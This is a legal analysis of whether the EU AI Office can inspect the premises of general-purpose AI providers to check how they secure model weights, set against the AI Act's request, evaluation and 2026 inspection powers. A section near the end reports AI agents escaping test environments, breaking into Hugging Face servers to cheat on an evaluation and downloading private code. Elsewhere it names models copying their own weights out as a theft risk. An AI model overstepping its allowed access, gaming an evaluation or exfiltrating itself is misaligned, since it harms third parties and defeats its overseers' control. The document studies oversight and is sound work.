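# On-site inspection of general-purpose AI providers: the EU AI Act compared with competition, banking and financial-resilience law

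## What must providers of powerful AI models secure, and how can a regulator check it?

In an on-site inspection, officials enter a company's premises to examine its records and equipment and question its staff. In the European Union (EU), competition authorities inspect suspected cartels this way, and the European Central Bank (ECB) inspects the banks it supervises. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to secure those models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. The Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to demand documents from these companies and test their models, but its rules on models do not expressly allow the Commission to enter their premises.

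### Model weights and theft

The most valuable thing a developer has to secure is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. Training takes a great deal of computing power and specialist labour, but the resulting weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on other hardware. The developer may not notice the theft because it still has the original.

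Theft also removes most of the protection around a model. A developer can filter what users type and what the model returns, or close the accounts of people who misuse it, but these controls run on the developer's servers and do not protect a stolen copy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but a thief can train the stolen copy further until it stops refusing. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's code for developers of such models, lists the removal of guardrails as a source of risk, along with model theft and weak infrastructure security. The harms it covers include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyber-attacks and the loss of human control over a model. The possible thieves it covers include outside attackers, the company's own staff and the model itself,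 which might copy its own weights out of the company.

### The model and the chatbot

The EU AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and a system built on it. A chatbot, for example, is an AI system, and the general-purpose AI model that produces its replies is one component. Another company may be using the same model in a programming tool or a customer-service line. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The rules on models still apply after someone builds the model into a system.

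The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if that company is established outside the Union.

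A 2026 amendment introduced on-site inspections for some AI systems, so whether officials may enter the place where something runs can depend on how the law classifies it.

### Which models, and who supervises them

The security duty applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its training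 suggests.

Few companies are involved so far. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs of the Code's safety and security chapter wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers. Their example models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They warned that the training-compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to keep the class narrow. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of July 2026. If the class stays near the size the chairs assumed, supervisors could plausibly deal with each company individually, as they do with large banks.

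The supervisor is the AI Office, which the Act defines as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office is short of staff. The chairs wanted its AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Any new inspections would rely on the same people.

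### The duty to secure the model and its infrastructure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four extra obligations on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under paragraph 1(d), ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

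The EU AI Act does not define "adequate", so the level of protection depends on the model and the threat. Nor does it define "physical infrastructure", and on a narrow reading a duty of *cyber*security might cover the software on the servers but not physical access to the room that houses them. The Act's *Recital 115* supports a broader reading. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised access and model theft as dangers, mentions servers alongside weights, algorithms and data sets as things to secure, and includes "cyber and physical access controls" among the means. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes it hard to argue that locks and guards fall outside the duty.

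Signatories to the Code of Practice make more detailed commitments. They agree to name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and to choose protections that meet that goal. For unreleased weights, they promise to keep a registry of every device and location that stores a copy, encrypt the copies, and trigger an alert when somebody copies weights to a device the company does not manage. They also agree to admit only required personnel to data centres and to inspect these sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices. They must explicitly authorise each person and program with access to the weights, recheck those permissions at least every six months, and limit the number of people who can reach the weights through interfaces that have not been specially hardened. They also commit to running background checks on staff who might get access and having specialists attack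 their defences from time to time.

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not by itself prove compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026. A company that does not sign must still meet the duty in Article 55 and use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

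Signatories may also replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, if they justify the change. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so the exemption widens as open models improve. The provisions on outside scrutiny are weaker than the rest, since the Code calls for independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate". Providers carry out the Code's site inspections themselves. The AI Office receives a report in which the provider describes its protections and explains why they suffice, together with any outside reviews.

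Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither humans nor AI can steal a model. The AI Office will have to decide how much of the companies' answers to believe.

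### Five ways to check a security claim

A provider might tell the AI Office that only twelve people can export the weights. The number is invented, and the Code sets none, but a signatory that limits direct access could well report something similar. A regulator can easily check the company's records to see that twelve people have permission. It is harder to check that nobody else is able to export the weights, because that depends on the whole organisation, including any forgotten administrator account and any technician who can pull a drive out of a server.

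**Reading documents.** An official obtains the access policy, the list of authorised accounts, the registry of stored copies and the log of past exports, and compares them. The comparison can disprove the claim, for example if the log shows an export by an account that is not on the list. It is much weaker as confirmation, because the company produced the documents and, unless the request is very precise, also selected them. Twelve accounts may also mean more than twelve people if colleagues share a password, which is why the Code restricts account sharing.

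**Questioning the provider.** Officials question people at the company, in writing or face to face, and follow up on the answers. If twelve people already have access, officials might ask who can add a thirteenth, whether anyone has to approve it, and who gets in if all twelve are unreachable during an outage. The answers can reveal an emergency account that the written policy leaves out. It matters who answers, because the engineer who runs the storage system knows things that the company's lawyer does not. Under the Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" about internal safeguards before it requests access to a model.

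**Testing remotely.** Officials or their experts can examine a model over a remote connection. Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides for access through APIs (the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model) and other technical means, and for access to source code. Such tests are well suited to finding out what a model can do. They can also cover one route to theft, because a tester can measure whether the interface limits how much output a user can draw from the model. They reveal almost nothing about the twelve people, because a model's replies don't show who holds the keys to its storage. Remote access to the company's permission system would reveal more, if the company granted it, but the tester would still see only the machines that the company had connected.

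**Entering the premises.** In an on-site inspection, the officials choose where to look. They can watch an administrator open the list of accounts on the live system, then ask an employee who is not on the list to attempt an export. In the server room, they can compare the machines in the racks with the registry and find out whose badges open the door. But a visit covers one site for a few days, so it does not help much if the weights are in a different building. A company with advance notice also has time to tidy up, which is why competition authorities arrive unannounced, in what lawyers call a dawn raid.

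**Simulating an attack.** Specialists who are not among the twelve try to steal the weights. They might send a forged email to an administrator, exploit a server that nobody has updated, or get past reception by posing as contractors. If they obtain a copy, or a harmless file planted in its place, the claim is false even if the documents support it. If they fail, that is good evidence for the claim but not proof, because the defences have only held against one team with limited time and money. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires some financial firms to undergo a long, covert exercise of this kind, called a threat-led penetration test. Signatories of the AI Code also promise simulated attacks, but they arrange these themselves.

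The AI Office has express powers to request documents from model providers, ask them questions and access their models. Article 55 also requires providers to protect their models' physical infrastructure. This leaves open who may inspect that infrastructure on site.

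## What can the AI Office demand from a model provider without entering its premises?

Articles 91 to 94 of the EU AI Act set out what the AI Office can demand from model providers and what rights the providers have. Article 101 sets the fines. The demands range from a request for documents to a request that the provider withdraw its model from the EU market. On its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", the talks that the Office has held with providers since 2025. The Office may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

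### Requests for documents and information

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that a provider must already draw up, such as its technical documentation, and any further information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The Act's panel of scientific experts may also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

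A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong answer. The company answers through its legal representatives or its lawyers, and it remains responsible for its lawyers' mistakes. The article does not let officials summon an employee. To check the claim that only twelve people can export the weights, the Office could demand records and a written explanation. But the company chooses who drafts the reply, so an engineer who knows about an emergency account may never see the question.

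A provider that ignores the request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and the company risks a fine only after that. Article 101 does not require a second request, so the Commission probably sends it by choice.

False answers are harder to handle than missing ones, because officials first have to notice that an answer is false. They can find out by comparing it with the company's other documents or by hearing from an insider. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes, along with a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

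### Evaluations of the model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Office can do this to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and in that case the Act does not require it to request documents first. An evaluation that checks whether a provider meets its security duty would most naturally rest on the compliance ground, so the Office would first have to request documents and find them inadequate.

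To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The provider must grant access. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it and might also ask it to take the model off the EU market, but officials cannot access the model themselves without the provider's cooperation.

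### Measures and binding commitments

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, take steps to mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and the summary of training data, and Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. The provision on compliance measures does not mention Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty.

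This omission makes it awkward for the Commission to order better security. If the Office learns from a provider's answers that the company stores unencrypted copies of its weights, the Commission cannot use the provision on compliance measures to demand encryption. It could request encryption to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. It could also request that the company withdraw the model, which seems disproportionate and would leave the unencrypted copies where they are. Or it could fine the company for breaching Article 55 and expect the fine to change its behaviour. Recital 164 of the Act describes requests for measures as a means of enforcing providers' obligations in general, so a court might treat the omission as a drafting error, but the article's binding text is narrower.

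The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation by offering remedies without a formal finding against them.

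### Rights of the provider and fines

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. RGPD's *Article 94* page summarises these as companies' rights to be told about procedures that affect them, to present their arguments and to challenge decisions.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies whether the provider broke a rule of the Act, ignored a request for information or gave a misleading answer, failed to carry out a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. The Commission can fine the provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 does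 not include one.

The difference would matter to a company with something to hide. Under Christoph's figures, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of at most €200 million for refusing to answer and €600 million for the poor security that an honest answer might reveal, so silence could be cheaper. Under the actual text, the maximum is €600 million in both cases, although the Commission must take account of the gravity and duration of the conduct and might fine a refusal less heavily in practice.

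The opening paragraph of Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose only fines. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually accumulate until a company complies, but only in a sentence about setting the amount. If a court read this literally, a company could pay one fine and keep refusing until the Commission brought a new case. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

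### What access to a model can include

In July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets rules for evaluations and fining proceedings. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Article 2 spells out the technical means that the Act mentions only briefly. Besides APIs, the Commission may request "internal access", source code, the model weights and "access to the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. It may also request access to inspect and modify the system's state while somebody is interacting with the model. The request can cover every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording does not rule out more.

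These kinds of access allow different tests. Over an API, an evaluator can ask the model questions much as a customer would. With the weights, an expert could train a copy further and measure how quickly it stops refusing dangerous requests. Employee-level access would be the most useful for checking security. If an official in Brussels logged in remotely with an ordinary engineer's permissions and could access the weights, that would disprove the claim about the twelve people.

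The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. The decision may also set minimum connection speeds. The provider may not impose "technical or other constraints" that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. A company that could read the evaluators' questions might work out what they were looking for and adjust the model before they finished. But logs also help a company detect theft, so an evaluator with unlogged access to the weights is a security risk, and an intruder who took over that account would be hard to spot. The regulation limits the measure to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but does not specify what should replace the logs while they are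 off.

The Commission must check whether an outside expert shares ownership, management or staff with any provider, and review any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess whether the expert has adequate information security, and can end the appointment if the expert later fails to protect business secrets. Providers may object to an expert, with reasons. The Commission can draw experts from a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

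The Commission can request information or access without first opening formal proceedings, which are governed by Article 5 of the regulation and may end in a fine. Under Article 5(3), it can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including measures that keep a model off the market, if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

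Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The regulation is based on provisions of the Act that authorise "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fining proceedings, and a provider subject to an order might well argue that a temporary ban is a new power rather than an arrangement. The order would also do little to fix a security problem, since a model withdrawn from sale in the EU would still be on the company's servers, where a thief could copy it.

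After the Commission issues preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding any time the case is before the Court of Justice.

### Could "access to the infrastructure" mean physical entry?

A lawyer for the Commission could try to read Article 2 as a right to visit the machines that host a model. The article lists hosting infrastructure separately from the model's weights and code. It also covers all levels of access that employees have, and some employees can enter the server room. The list is also open-ended. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* quotes an earlier version that ended with employee-level access, but the drafters widened the final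 text so that access "may include but is not limited to" that level.

A broad view of the Office's powers has some academic support. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the powers of national market surveillance authorities, including unannounced on-site inspections and entry to business premises, then states that the AI Office has "similar powers" over providers of models with systemic risk. The paper makes this comparison in one sentence and does not say that the similar powers include entry.

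The arguments against a right to enter premises are stronger. The implementing regulation can only work out the details of Article 92(3), which provides for access to the model through APIs and technical means. In computing, access to infrastructure ordinarily means permission to log in. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft's broad access powers but read the hosting infrastructure as one of Article 92(3)'s "technical means and tools". Article 101 also penalises failure to give access to the model, without mentioning premises.

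Under Recital 164, the Office can investigate by requesting documents and information, conducting evaluations and requesting measures. The recital does not mention inspections. Neither does Article 10(3) of the implementing regulation, which lists investigative steps that restart the five-year limitation period, including requests for information, requests for access and invitations to a structured dialogue. The omission from Article 10(3) proves little by itself, because the list is not exhaustive and also omits interim measures, which the regulation plainly allows.

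The lack of any procedure for a visit is stronger evidence that the AI Office has no power to enter a provider's premises. Laws that let officials into a company's premises normally say who may enter, what they may examine or copy, and whether a judge must approve. The implementing regulation has no such rules, although it is detailed enough to prescribe the font size and margins of a provider's written observations. The only premises it mentions are the Commission's own, where a company's lawyers may read the file. EU courts require a clear legal basis for officials to enter business premises without consent, and they are unlikely to accept the word "access" as one.

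A limited visit is still conceivable. If a provider considers its weights too sensitive to expose over an outside connection, the Commission's decision might allow evaluators to work at a secure terminal in the provider's office. They would be there only to use the terminal and could not enter the server room or open a cabinet. The 2026 amendment added an express inspection power in Article 75a, but it concerns AI systems.

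Even remote access may not cover the provider's security measures. Article 92 allows evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model" to assess the provider's compliance, including with its cybersecurity duty. But a provider could object that its badge system and staff permissions are not part of the model. The reference to hosting infrastructure helps the Commission, but it is untested. If the objection succeeded, the Commission would also struggle to request security improvements under Article 93, because its power to request mitigation depends on an evaluation's findings.

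### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a spokesman cited in Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests.

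Probably only a minority of the companies had to answer questions about security. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, while the security questions were aimed at developers of the most advanced models. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive that request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission asked about cybersecurity and physical protection, how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

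### Agents that left their test environments

Two incidents in the summer had already made these questions urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

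Faisal reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated.

The agents broke into other organisations' systems, and a test environment that fails to contain an agent may also fail to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company.

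On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

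Stanciuc dates these requests to October. It is unclear how separate they were from the August requests, since Virkkunen described much the same topics on both occasions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that on 9 October, at a special meeting of the scientific panel about loss of control over models, Virkkunen said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

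An evaluation under Article 92 would be an odd way to follow up, because retesting the models could show that they can escape, which both companies have already admitted. To find out what the agents did in July and which safeguards failed, investigators would need to see the records of the test environment and talk to the people who ran it. They can request the records under Article 91, but the companies would choose which ones to hand over.

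### Does the Act cover testing?

The companies may also dispute the Commission's right to ask. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks the drafters never envisaged agents that escape during a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent broke out.

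In the same report, an anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. In the official's view, however, the Act applies once a model has escaped and affects the EU market, and the Hugging Face incident met that condition because it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Some of the models may already have been on the market, which would make the exemption harder to invoke. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and Faisal lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the Anthropic models, alongside one that Anthropic had not released. A provider could still argue that the exemption protects tests on new versions.

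The official's position has a practical drawback even if it is correct in law. The Commission could not examine how a company contains an unreleased model until the containment had failed and somebody in the EU had felt the effects. A developer's newest weights, probably the most attractive to a thief, may also be on its servers for months before release. If the exemption is as broad as Scannell argues, the Act might not require the developer to protect them during that time.

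### Staff and the next step

Stan put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36 in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the Office who works on AI safety, based on an answer from Virkkunen. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Thirty-six people can closely read the replies of a handful of companies, but they would have trouble also running evaluations with full employee-level access, which would require specialists in each company's systems.

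In early December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc relays that the proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Opening proceedings would bring a fine closer but would not give investigators a new way to check those replies, because the Commission can already use all its powers over model providers.

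## Does the inspection power added in 2026 reach model providers?

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office an express power to enter a company's premises, but only to supervise AI systems. Officials could visit the maker of a chatbot to check the chatbot, but not to check how the company secures the model behind it. If they came across evidence about the model during the visit, it is unclear whether they could use it.

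### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, supervise most AI systems. But Article 75(1) of the amended Act makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed both. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, while a national authority supervises a tutoring app that a start-up builds on those models.

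The AI Office is also exclusively responsible for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, which the Digital Services Act defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company made both the system and the model. These include AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and AI that helps run critical infrastructure. The police, border authorities, many financial institutions and the courts also stay under national supervision. A company that only uses another company's chatbot stays under national supervision too, unless both belong to the same group.

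The duties that the AI Office can check for an ordinary chatbot are fairly light. The provider must tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to introduce the marking. The Act also bans some kinds of AI.

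### An inspection, step by step

Suppose the AI Office doubts that an American company with an office in Dublin marks the images its chatbot generates. The AI Office could first ask for information. If it makes a "simple request", the company may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. If it issues a decision instead, the company must answer. The AI Office could also go straight to an inspection under Article 75a(4), which does not require it to request documents or open a formal investigation first.

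**Notice.** The AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based, but it does not have to warn the company. Officials must explain the investigation's subject and purpose, the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice, but only "when conducting an inspection".

Unannounced on-site inspections seem lawful. The final article refers to Article 14(4) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general market surveillance law, and point (d) of that provision covers them. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), expressly allowed inspections "announced or unannounced", but the final article omits these words.

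The officials may enter the company's business premises, land and property, examine "books, data and other material relevant to the execution of their tasks" in any medium, and take copies. In Dublin they might compare the specification for the image marks with the logs of the server that applies them. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to help, but the article gives the right of entry only to the Office's own officials.

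**Questions.** Officials may ask the company's representatives or staff to explain facts and documents, and may record the answers. This is an advantage over the written requests that model providers receive under Article 91, because the company does not choose who replies. An inspector who doubts the company's official account of the marking system can question the engineer who maintains it. The questions must relate to the subject and purpose of the inspection.

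If an inspection lasts more than a day, officials can seal rooms and records so that nobody changes anything overnight. The AI Office can separately order the company to keep data and documents that the Office may need later.

If the company keeps the officials out, the national authority must help them and, where appropriate, call in the police. If a country requires a judge's permission for this, the AI Office must apply for it, and can do so in advance as a precaution.

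The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement, how serious it is and how the company is involved. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect is lawful. The AI Office can begin an inspection without a formal investigation, but it would be wise to have grounds for suspicion that it can explain to a judge.

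Under Article 75c, the AI Office can fine a company that disobeys an inspection decision up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The maximum for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request is 1% or €7.5 million, whereas Article 101 allows up to 3% or €15 million when a model provider gives such answers. The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty until the company lets the officials in or gives complete answers.

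The ceiling on the daily penalty is badly drafted. It is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for the previous financial year. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million a day. Read literally, the phrase could also mean 5% of annual turnover, or €1 billion a day, which no court is likely to consider proportionate. Even the lower figure would make a long refusal expensive. Article 101 has no comparable list of daily penalties.

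The AI Office can ask a national authority to carry out the inspection on its behalf instead of sending its own staff. The national officials then use their powers under national law. For an office with few inspectors, this may become the usual method.

### Why the power stops short of models

Article 75a(4) allows inspections "to carry out the tasks assigned to it under this Section". That is Section 3 of the Act's chapter on enforcement, where Article 75(1) assigns the task of supervising AI systems. The AI Office's powers over model providers, in Articles 91 to 93, are in Section 5 of the same chapter. A visit to check compliance with the duty in Article 55 to secure a model and its physical infrastructure would serve a task under Section 5, and so fall outside the wording of Article 75a(4).

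A lawyer for the Commission could try to get round this through the definitions, but they only establish what kind of company officials may visit. The officials may enter the premises of "the operator concerned". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, an online edition that prints the Act's definitions alongside the article, shows that "operator" includes a provider and that "provider" includes a company that develops a general-purpose model, so a model developer is literally an operator. The opening words of the paragraph still restrict the purpose of the visit, and Article 75c refers to operators "falling within the scope of Article 75(1)", which covers only systems.

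High-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants, offer a more promising route because the Act sets cybersecurity requirements for the systems themselves. If a model developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office could inspect the tool's defences, some of which might also protect the model inside it. However, these requirements will not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027. They also concern the tool's resistance to attack, so a company could dispute whether they cover the theft of model weights from a storage server.

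It is also doubtful that an all-purpose chatbot could count as high-risk. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' remarks, Austria argued that a high-risk system must have a limited, specified purpose, which a general-purpose system lacks. If Austria is right, the companies with the most valuable weights could avoid inspection by this route by not selling specialised high-risk tools.

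The power of entry is also limited to premises "located in the Union", so officials may visit a provider's Dublin office but not its data centre in Oregon. This limit does not appear in the provisions on examining data and questioning staff, and the AI Office may also inspect remotely. Officials in Dublin could therefore argue that they may read any relevant record that the provider's computers there can open, even if the file is stored on a server in America. The phrase about examining material on any medium supports this argument, but it does not mention location.

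Even within the Union, Article 75a may exclude some buildings, because it covers the premises "of the operator concerned". If a chatbot maker rents servers in a cloud company's data centre, the cloud company could object that the building is not the chatbot maker's. Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020 is broader, since it covers premises that a company uses for its business.

Recital 33 of the amendment makes it hard for the AI Office to rely on that broader wording. Article 75a(1) gives the AI Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority, and the article then sets specific conditions for some of them, including inspections. According to the recital, where such conditions exist, the AI Office "may not circumvent the conditions and limits" by using a related general power. Recitals are not binding, but under this one the AI Office could not cite the 2019 regulation to enter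 premises outside the Union, and probably could not cite it to enter the cloud company's building either. The AI Office can still use general powers that have no specific conditions, such as the power to order a system's withdrawal from the market.

### Evidence about a model found by accident

To check the image marks, the officials in Dublin ask to see who can change the server that applies them. The company gives them one access list for all its production machines. According to the list, forty accounts can export the weights of the company's most capable model. Some months earlier, in reply to a request under Article 91, the company had told the AI Office that only twelve people could. The officials copy the list. Can the Commission use it in a case about the model's security?

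Article 75a(8) provides that information collected under the article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". No court has ruled on what that means for evidence about a model, and the amendment's recitals do not address it, so the arguments below are interpretation.

The Commission's best argument rests on the word "Regulation", because the AI Act is a single regulation and the duty to secure models is part of it. When the drafters wanted a narrower scope, they wrote "this Section", as they did four paragraphs earlier for the tasks that justify an inspection. Under recital 32, officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. The same office supervises AI systems and models, and the amendment sets no similar restriction on using information about one to supervise the other.

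The company would first argue from the word "only" that paragraph 8 restricts how the AI Office may use information it has lawfully collected, and does not expand what it may collect. It would say the officials were entitled to examine material relevant to their task, which was to check the marking of images. They had told the company this when they arrived, and if they needed a judge's permission, the judge assessed the measures against that subject. If they could use the evidence under any other part of the Act, the Commission could use a minor question about a chatbot as a pretext to search for evidence about a model, and so gain in practice an inspection power that Articles 91 to 93 do not contain. The company could add that EU competition law limits the use of evidence to the purpose for which officials gathered it.

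The outcome probably depends on how the officials found the list. Here the company handed it over in answer to a legitimate question, and the entries about the weights were on the same pages as those about the image server. A court could accept the copy as lawfully obtained, and paragraph 8 would then favour the Commission. The case would be different if the officials had finished with the image marks and moved on to the security team's filing cabinets. They would have had no power to examine those files because the files were unrelated to their task, and the broad wording of paragraph 8 would not change that.

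The Commission may not need to settle the argument, because it could leave the list out of the file and send a new request under Article 91 for the names of all accounts with export rights on a given date. The company would have to answer fully or risk a fine, and it would know that the officials had seen the list. It might object that the request itself came from misused information, but that objection seems weaker, because the Commission can request such records without any suspicion and could have done so even if nobody had gone to Dublin.

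An accidental find is therefore more useful as a lead than as proof. It also depends heavily on luck, because the AI Office cannot lawfully plan a visit to a chatbot team in the hope of finding a document about weight security.

### How the inspection power took shape

Article 75 of the original AI Act of 2024 gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider also made the model. Those powers included entry to premises under Regulation 2019/1020, but the Act contained no detailed inspection rules for the Office. The amendment replaced this version of Article 75 six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026.

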